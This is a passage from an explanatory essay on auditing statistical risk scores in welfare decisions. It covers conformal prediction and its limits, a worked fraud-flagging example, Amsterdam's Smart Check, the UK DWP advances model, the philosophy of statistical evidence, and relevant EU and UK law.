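|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20% | 40% | 0–20% |
| 40 and over | 80% | 70% | 10–30% |
| Everyone | 50% | 55% | 5–25% |

The programme's average gain is 5 points, but it is now proven to leave at least 5% of people without a job they would otherwise have had. Offering it only to people under 40 would avoid the proven harm, though it could still harm up to 20% of them.

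Kallus applied the method to an experiment with unemployed people in France. Moving them from private to public job counselling had a slightly positive average effect. The lower bound on harm was zero without data on their characteristics, but with those data the bound and its confidence interval were above zero, so the change must have left some people worse off. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

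The bounds require random assignment, or measurements of everything that affects both who gets the programme and how they fare. They can't identify who is harmed. Kallus suggests starting with people whose predicted average effect is zero or negative, such as the over-40s in the example. An agency that wants to fix the programme also needs to know how it causes harm. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) extends the bounds to separate direct harm from harm through an intermediate effect.

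### Conformal prediction

Instead of testing a model's errors after the fact, a developer can attach a range to each prediction. Conformal prediction does this for any model and guarantees how often the ranges will contain the true outcome. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a doctor wants to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, with 90% coverage:

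1. Train a model on part of the data and set aside other patients, say 99 of them.
2. Calculate how far the model's prediction was from the actual result for each of the 99, ignoring the direction.
3. Sort these errors and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 8 mmHg.
4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus 8. If the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg, the range is 4 to 20.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other errors. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, although the ranges will then be wide.

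The 90% is an average over patients. If a tenth of patients are under 25, the ranges could contain the true result for 60% of them and 93% of everyone else, and the overall rate would still be about 90%. Barber and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the doctor's ranges are always wrong for patients under 25. A patient who hears "90%" will take it to mean 90% for people like them, which is an ecological inference error unless somebody has checked the rate for that group.

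The method is also of little use for yes/no outcomes that are hard to predict. If a borrower's risk of default is 30%, neither "will default" nor "won't default" is right 90% of the time, so the prediction usually has to include both. A lender would rather have a range for the probability itself.

### Why nobody can guarantee accuracy for every individual

Ideally, the ranges would have 90% coverage for every profile, meaning every exact combination of recorded characteristics. Barber and colleagues explain that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions when the characteristics are continuous measurements, such as weight or income to the last cent. With such measurements, no earlier patient has exactly the same profile as the new one. Doctors normally assume that similar patients respond similarly, but a guarantee without assumptions must also hold if the new patient's profile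 is an exception. The data can't rule out such an exception, so the ranges must be infinitely wide on average.

Barber and colleagues prove that it hardly helps to relax the requirement to good coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Suppose the target is 95% and there are 1,000 patients, each with a unique profile, so that any collection of patients can count as a group. A group of 100 may then contain at most 5 patients whose ranges are wrong. If 6 of the 1,000 ranges were wrong, those 6 patients and 94 others would form a group with only 94% coverage. So at most 5 of the 1,000 ranges can be wrong, which means overall coverage must be at least 99.5%. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, 99.5% ranges are about 43% wider than 95% ranges, but if extreme errors are more common, the difference can be far larger.

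The result for probabilities is worse. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, shows that if profiles never repeat, any assumption-free interval for a person's probability must usually be wide enough to include the person's actual outcome, which is 0 or 1. As Imrey and Dawid argued for violence-risk tools, we can't tell from records with one outcome per profile whether everyone has a 30% risk or each outcome is already fixed. The interval must be valid in both cases. By Barber's formula, a 90% interval must average at least 83 percentage points in length if everyone's risk is 30%, and at least 25 points if it is 5%. More records would not lower these minimums. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for the median of a numerical outcome.

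Repeated profiles matter because they show whether people with identical records have different outcomes. Lee and Barber (2021) prove in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that the intervals can shrink as data accumulate if the number of common profiles is well below the square of the sample size. With 10,000 borrowers and a million equally common profiles, about 50 pairs of borrowers would share a profile. If everyone had a 30% risk, about 42% of those pairs would have different outcomes, but none would if each profile's outcome were fixed, so even a few matching pairs can distinguish the two explanations.

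These results rule out guarantees without assumptions, but they still allow good estimates. A developer who assumes that risk changes smoothly with income and age can report a much narrower interval. The auditor should ask what the developer assumed, because the data can't fully confirm it.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

A guarantee becomes possible if the developer chooses the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues modify split conformal prediction to calculate a separate margin for each group from the errors of that group's members alone. A patient who belongs to several groups gets the widest of those groups' margins. If errors are larger for patients under 25, those patients get wider ranges. The ranges stay close to the best possible width as long as the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers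 another method with exact guarantees over chosen groups.

Small groups remain a problem because a group needs at least 9 members with known outcomes before the method can give a finite 90% range. With exactly 9, the margin is the largest error among them. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) compared methods on simulated data, medical images and hospital records. With few cases, methods that calibrated each group separately tended to give ranges that were too wide, while using a single margin for everyone gave narrower ranges but large gaps in coverage between groups. The paper's own method kept those gaps small with ranges of competitive width.

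*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) instead limits an average of the miss rates across similar cases, giving more weight to high rates. This discourages severe failures but does not guarantee 90% coverage for any one profile.

Even an exact guarantee for a chosen group is an average over its members. Ranges that contain the true value for 90% of patients under 25 could still miss it for most of those with kidney disease. If doctors treat these patients differently, the developer should add them to the list of groups and collect enough cases to calculate their margin.

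## Deciding what a group-based score may be used for

A score that passes every test so far can still be the wrong basis for a decision. An agency can use it to plan for a population, to choose whom to review, or to decide against a person. Choosing whom to review requires stronger evidence than planning does, and deciding against a person requires much stronger evidence, because an error about one person does more harm in each successive use.

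### A benefit fraud score in numbers

Suppose 3% of 10,000 benefit claimants commit fraud. A model catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Fraud | No fraud | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 210 | 970 | 1,180 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 8,730 | 8,820 |
| All | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

**Planning.** An agency deciding how many investigators to hire needs only the total of 300, so errors about individuals do no harm if they cancel out.

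Reviewing 1,180 people chosen at random would find about 35 cases of fraud, while reviewing the 1,180 the model flags finds 210. That is a good reason to review the flagged claims first. But 82% of the people flagged will be honest, so using the model is easier to justify if a review means asking for a recent payslip, which is a small burden, than if it means freezing payments or visiting someone's home.

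**Penalty.** Only 18% of the flagged claimants committed fraud, so stopping all their benefits would punish 970 honest people in order to catch 210. The low figure comes from how rare fraud is:

odds of fraud after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false flag rate)

This gives odds of (3 / 97) × (0.70 / 0.10) = 0.216, or a probability of 18%. At the same detection rate, a flag would mean a 95% chance of fraud only if the model wrongly flagged no more than about 11 of the 9,700 honest claimants.

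Having a human review flagged claims before anyone is penalized helps, but perhaps less than people expect. If reviewers recognized 90% of the real fraud among the flagged claims and wrongly confirmed 5% of the honest ones, they would penalize 189 guilty people and about 49 innocent ones, so one penalty in five would be a mistake. Reducing that to one in twenty would require reviewers who wrongly confirm only 1% of the honest claims.

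### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to help decide which welfare applications to investigate, and tested it more openly than most governments test such models. It scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, to predict which were "investigation-worthy". It did not use nationality, sex or age. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model's output was only advisory. One employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

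An investigation is still a serious matter. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam therefore wanted to carry out fewer investigations and have a higher share of them find a real problem.

The journalists obtained results for the original model, broken down by group:

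| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. When two groups have different rates of the outcome, an imperfect model generally can't equalize all of these measures. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a sensible choice for a review tool, but for a penalty the last row would matter more because it shows how often a flag is wrong.

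To even out the figures in the second row, the developers reweighted past cases in the training data by nationality. This worked on the test data but widened a gap that already disadvantaged full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting bias on one characteristic would not protect people who combine several, such as women with a migration background.

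The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

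One likely cause of the extra flags is a mismatch between the training data and the applicants. The city trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which it had labelled investigation-worthy. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the wider population. The cut-off was a score of 0.56. If the score was calibrated to data with half the cases positive, and the true share among applicants was 7%, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a probability of about 9% that an application is investigation-worthy. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the cut-off was too low, but points out that raising it would not obviously have removed the new bias.

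A council that represents benefit recipients had opposed the project from the start, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A low fraud rate is a strong argument against intrusive checks, for the reasons in the worked example, though it doesn't rule out all checks. But Loek Berkers, the city's former data scientist, fairly points out that dropping the model meant going back to caseworkers, whose flags the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

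### The UK's advances model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a similar model since 2021. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, a loan to cover the wait for their first payment. The model estimates the risk that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee.

Two features of the design are worth copying. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the employee doesn't see the score or know that the referral came from the model. The department also mixes in some requests that the model rated as low risk, to estimate how much fraud the model misses.

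The assessment found the model 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. This ratio supports using the model to choose whom to review, but it can't show how often a referral is right. If 1% of all requests are fraudulent, about 3% of the referred ones are. If 10% are, the figure is 29%. The results by group are ratios too:

| Group | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral is correct |
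|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals (compared with UK nationals) | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Aged 16–24 (compared with 35–44) | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45–54 (compared with 35–44) | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 (compared with 35–44) | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |

A referral counts as "correct" if the employee refused the advance. People aged 55–65 were referred more often and a smaller share of those referrals was correct, so an honest request from this group was at least 2.8 times as likely to end in a needless review. The model also did poorly on non-UK nationals by Amsterdam's standard, because it wrongly referred them more than twice as often.

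DWP admitted in this July 2025 assessment that for some age groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it. It kept using the model in the meantime, arguing that a human makes every decision and that honest people the model flags typically wait only one extra day. A one-day delay is small, but the typical wait doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. The figures predate both the promised retraining and an effectiveness assessment covered in DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

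The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the nationality gap. It reports in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was assured, based on classified information, that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model", and it took no further action. This is weak reassurance because a model can refer one nationality more often through correlated inputs, as Smart Check did, and the 2.27 ratio exists whatever the inputs are.

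The savings have been small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's top official, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. That is at most about £700 per rejected request. Trendall (2026) calculates in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the rejections amount to less than 0.2% of advances, and reports that DWP would not say whether the savings exceed the model's cost.

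DWP replies that its controls as a whole have prevented far more fraud. Its estimate of fraud and error on advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. The drop may be real, but the two ranges overlap heavily, and Schofield concedes that the department has no formal random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent.

### The November 2026 live test

The department is now extending this approach to people who already receive Universal Credit. Targeted Case Reviews check whether claimants get the right amount, and Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* says they can uncover underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud. In December 2024 the minister Andrew Western told Parliament, in *Universal Credit* (2024), that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select cases for review. By November 2026 it was testing an AI model to select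 them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions.

A month before that report, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation. The government answered, in Spencer and Greenwood's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that no such model refers claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the advances model only if a review by an employee doesn't count as an investigation. The distinction is reasonable, but the department should still publish referral and error rates, which the MP had also asked for.

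The same answer puts benefit fraud at 2.2%. DWP measures this as a share of spending, so it would be a mistake to use it as the share of claimants who commit fraud. A few large frauds could produce the same 2.2% as many small ones.

### How caseworkers treat risk scores

All these governments rely on staff to catch the model's mistakes. Some of the best evidence on whether staff do so comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. They see a risk score from 1 to 20 alongside the caller's account.

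For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores were wrong. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the model alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children, and that the screeners reduced it to 9%.

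The screeners could correct the model because they had information it lacked and the authority to disagree with it. Human review is much less useful when the reviewer sees only the data the model used. The results come from one county, so they don't establish a general rule about caseworkers. Robodebt's compliance officers had the power to check people's records but mostly sent the debt notices anyway.

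For fraud, hiding the score from reviewers, as DWP does, seems better than showing it. A reviewer who sees "high risk" may read an ambiguous bank statement as suspicious, and then treat the score and the statement as separate pieces of evidence. But a reviewer who doesn't know why a case was selected may check the wrong facts. Telling the reviewer which fact to verify, without the score, would avoid most of this problem.

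### The dispute over statistical evidence

An 18% probability is too low to justify a penalty on almost any view. It is harder to say whether any probability would be high enough. Philosophers often discuss this question using the gatecrasher case from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, and the organizers know that only 499 paid. They sue one spectator, with no other evidence. The chance that this person didn't pay is 50.1%, and civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet most people think the organizers should lose. If these numbers were enough to win, the organizers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

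One side holds that people are entitled to be judged on their own conduct. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence must have a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did. A witness saw this spectator climb the fence because the spectator climbed it, whereas the head count has no such link to any one person. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that if this spectator had paid, the statistical case against them would have been practically the same, but the witness would probably have given different evidence. They also worry that if the head count is enough to lose a case, people have less reason to pay for a ticket, because paying won't protect them.

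Frederick Schauer defends the other side in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that all evidence is general. We trust a witness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, and that is a fact about other witnesses. If so, we should judge evidence by how accurate it is and who bears the errors. This argument is strong if 990 of the 1,000 spectators didn't pay. A court that ignores this figure but accepts a witness who is right 80% of the time will make more mistakes, some of them at the expense of innocent people.

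In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2022), Renée Jorgensen interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a right to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. This interpretation allows statistical prediction only if people can anticipate and avoid the facts that count against them. It also rules out treating unchosen traits or signs of unjust disadvantage as evidence of lawbreaking.

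Jorgensen writes about criminal law, but her test is useful for welfare too. A claimant can choose to declare a second job. But Smart Check also considered how many addresses an applicant had on file, and people who can't find stable housing have little control over that. The test also conflicts with secrecy. According to Trendall, DWP redacted 17 fields of its public record on the advances model because the details might help fraudsters. Claimants therefore can't know what to avoid, which may be tolerable when the model only triggers a check that ends within a day but would not be for a penalty.

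An agency can act well without settling the dispute. Schauer's view requires accuracy that fraud scores rarely have, and Thomson's requires evidence about the claimant. A payslip or bank record that shows undeclared income meets both requirements.

### Legal limits in the EU and the UK

European law partly follows the distinction between a review and a penalty. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, generally bans fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that national law allows, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

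Since the SCHUFA ruling, a nominal human check isn't enough to avoid Article 22 if staff rely heavily on the score. An agency that says its staff make the decisions should therefore record how often they disagree with the model, because the claim is hard to defend if they almost never do.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced the country's version of Article 22. The new rules allow fully automated decisions in more cases, provided people can learn about them, contest them and get a human to intervene. Automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain tightly restricted.

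The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Systems that score individuals' credit are also high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Developers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, document the system and design it for human oversight. Public bodies and lenders that use a high-risk system must assess its impact on fundamental rights, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

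The Act originally set the high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties for systems of this kind, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A developer should check the amended text before relying on either date.

Since 2 February 2025, the law has prohibited using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Whether it covers a welfare model probably depends on whether the model predicts criminal fraud or merely an incorrect claim, which gives agencies another reason to define the target precisely.

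### Choices open to an auditor

An auditor who finds that a score can't support its intended use has several options short of scrapping it.

In the worked example, the agency could collect individual data by asking all 1,180 flagged claimants for one document that bears directly on the suspected error, and investigate further only if the document shows a discrepancy. It should also check a random sample of the 8,820 people who weren't flagged. About 1% of them committed fraud, so 500 checks would find about five cases, enough for a rough idea of what the model misses.

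**The stated uncertainty should be wider.** The 18% figure assumes that exactly 3% of claimants commit fraud. With the same detection and false flag rates, the figure would be 7% if the true share were 1%, and 27% if the true share were 5%. An agency that doesn't know the share should report the whole range.

A model can **abstain** from scoring people about whom it has too little evidence. Claimants aged 66 and over are an obvious case, as they made up only 0.1% of DWP's data. DWP's model referred them 49 times as often as people aged 35–44, and those referrals were less than a quarter as likely to be correct. These ratios are unreliable because the group is so small, which is itself a reason to leave it to ordinary checks. Abstaining must not count against claimants, because it would then be another way of flagging them.

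The auditor can approve a score for selecting claims to review but prohibit its use as a ground for refusing, reducing or reclaiming a benefit. The software should enforce this limit, because a written rule is easy to forget once the score is in someone's file. It can send the reviewer the claim without the score, require a reason based on the claimant's own records before anyone issues a penalty, and delete the score when the review ends.
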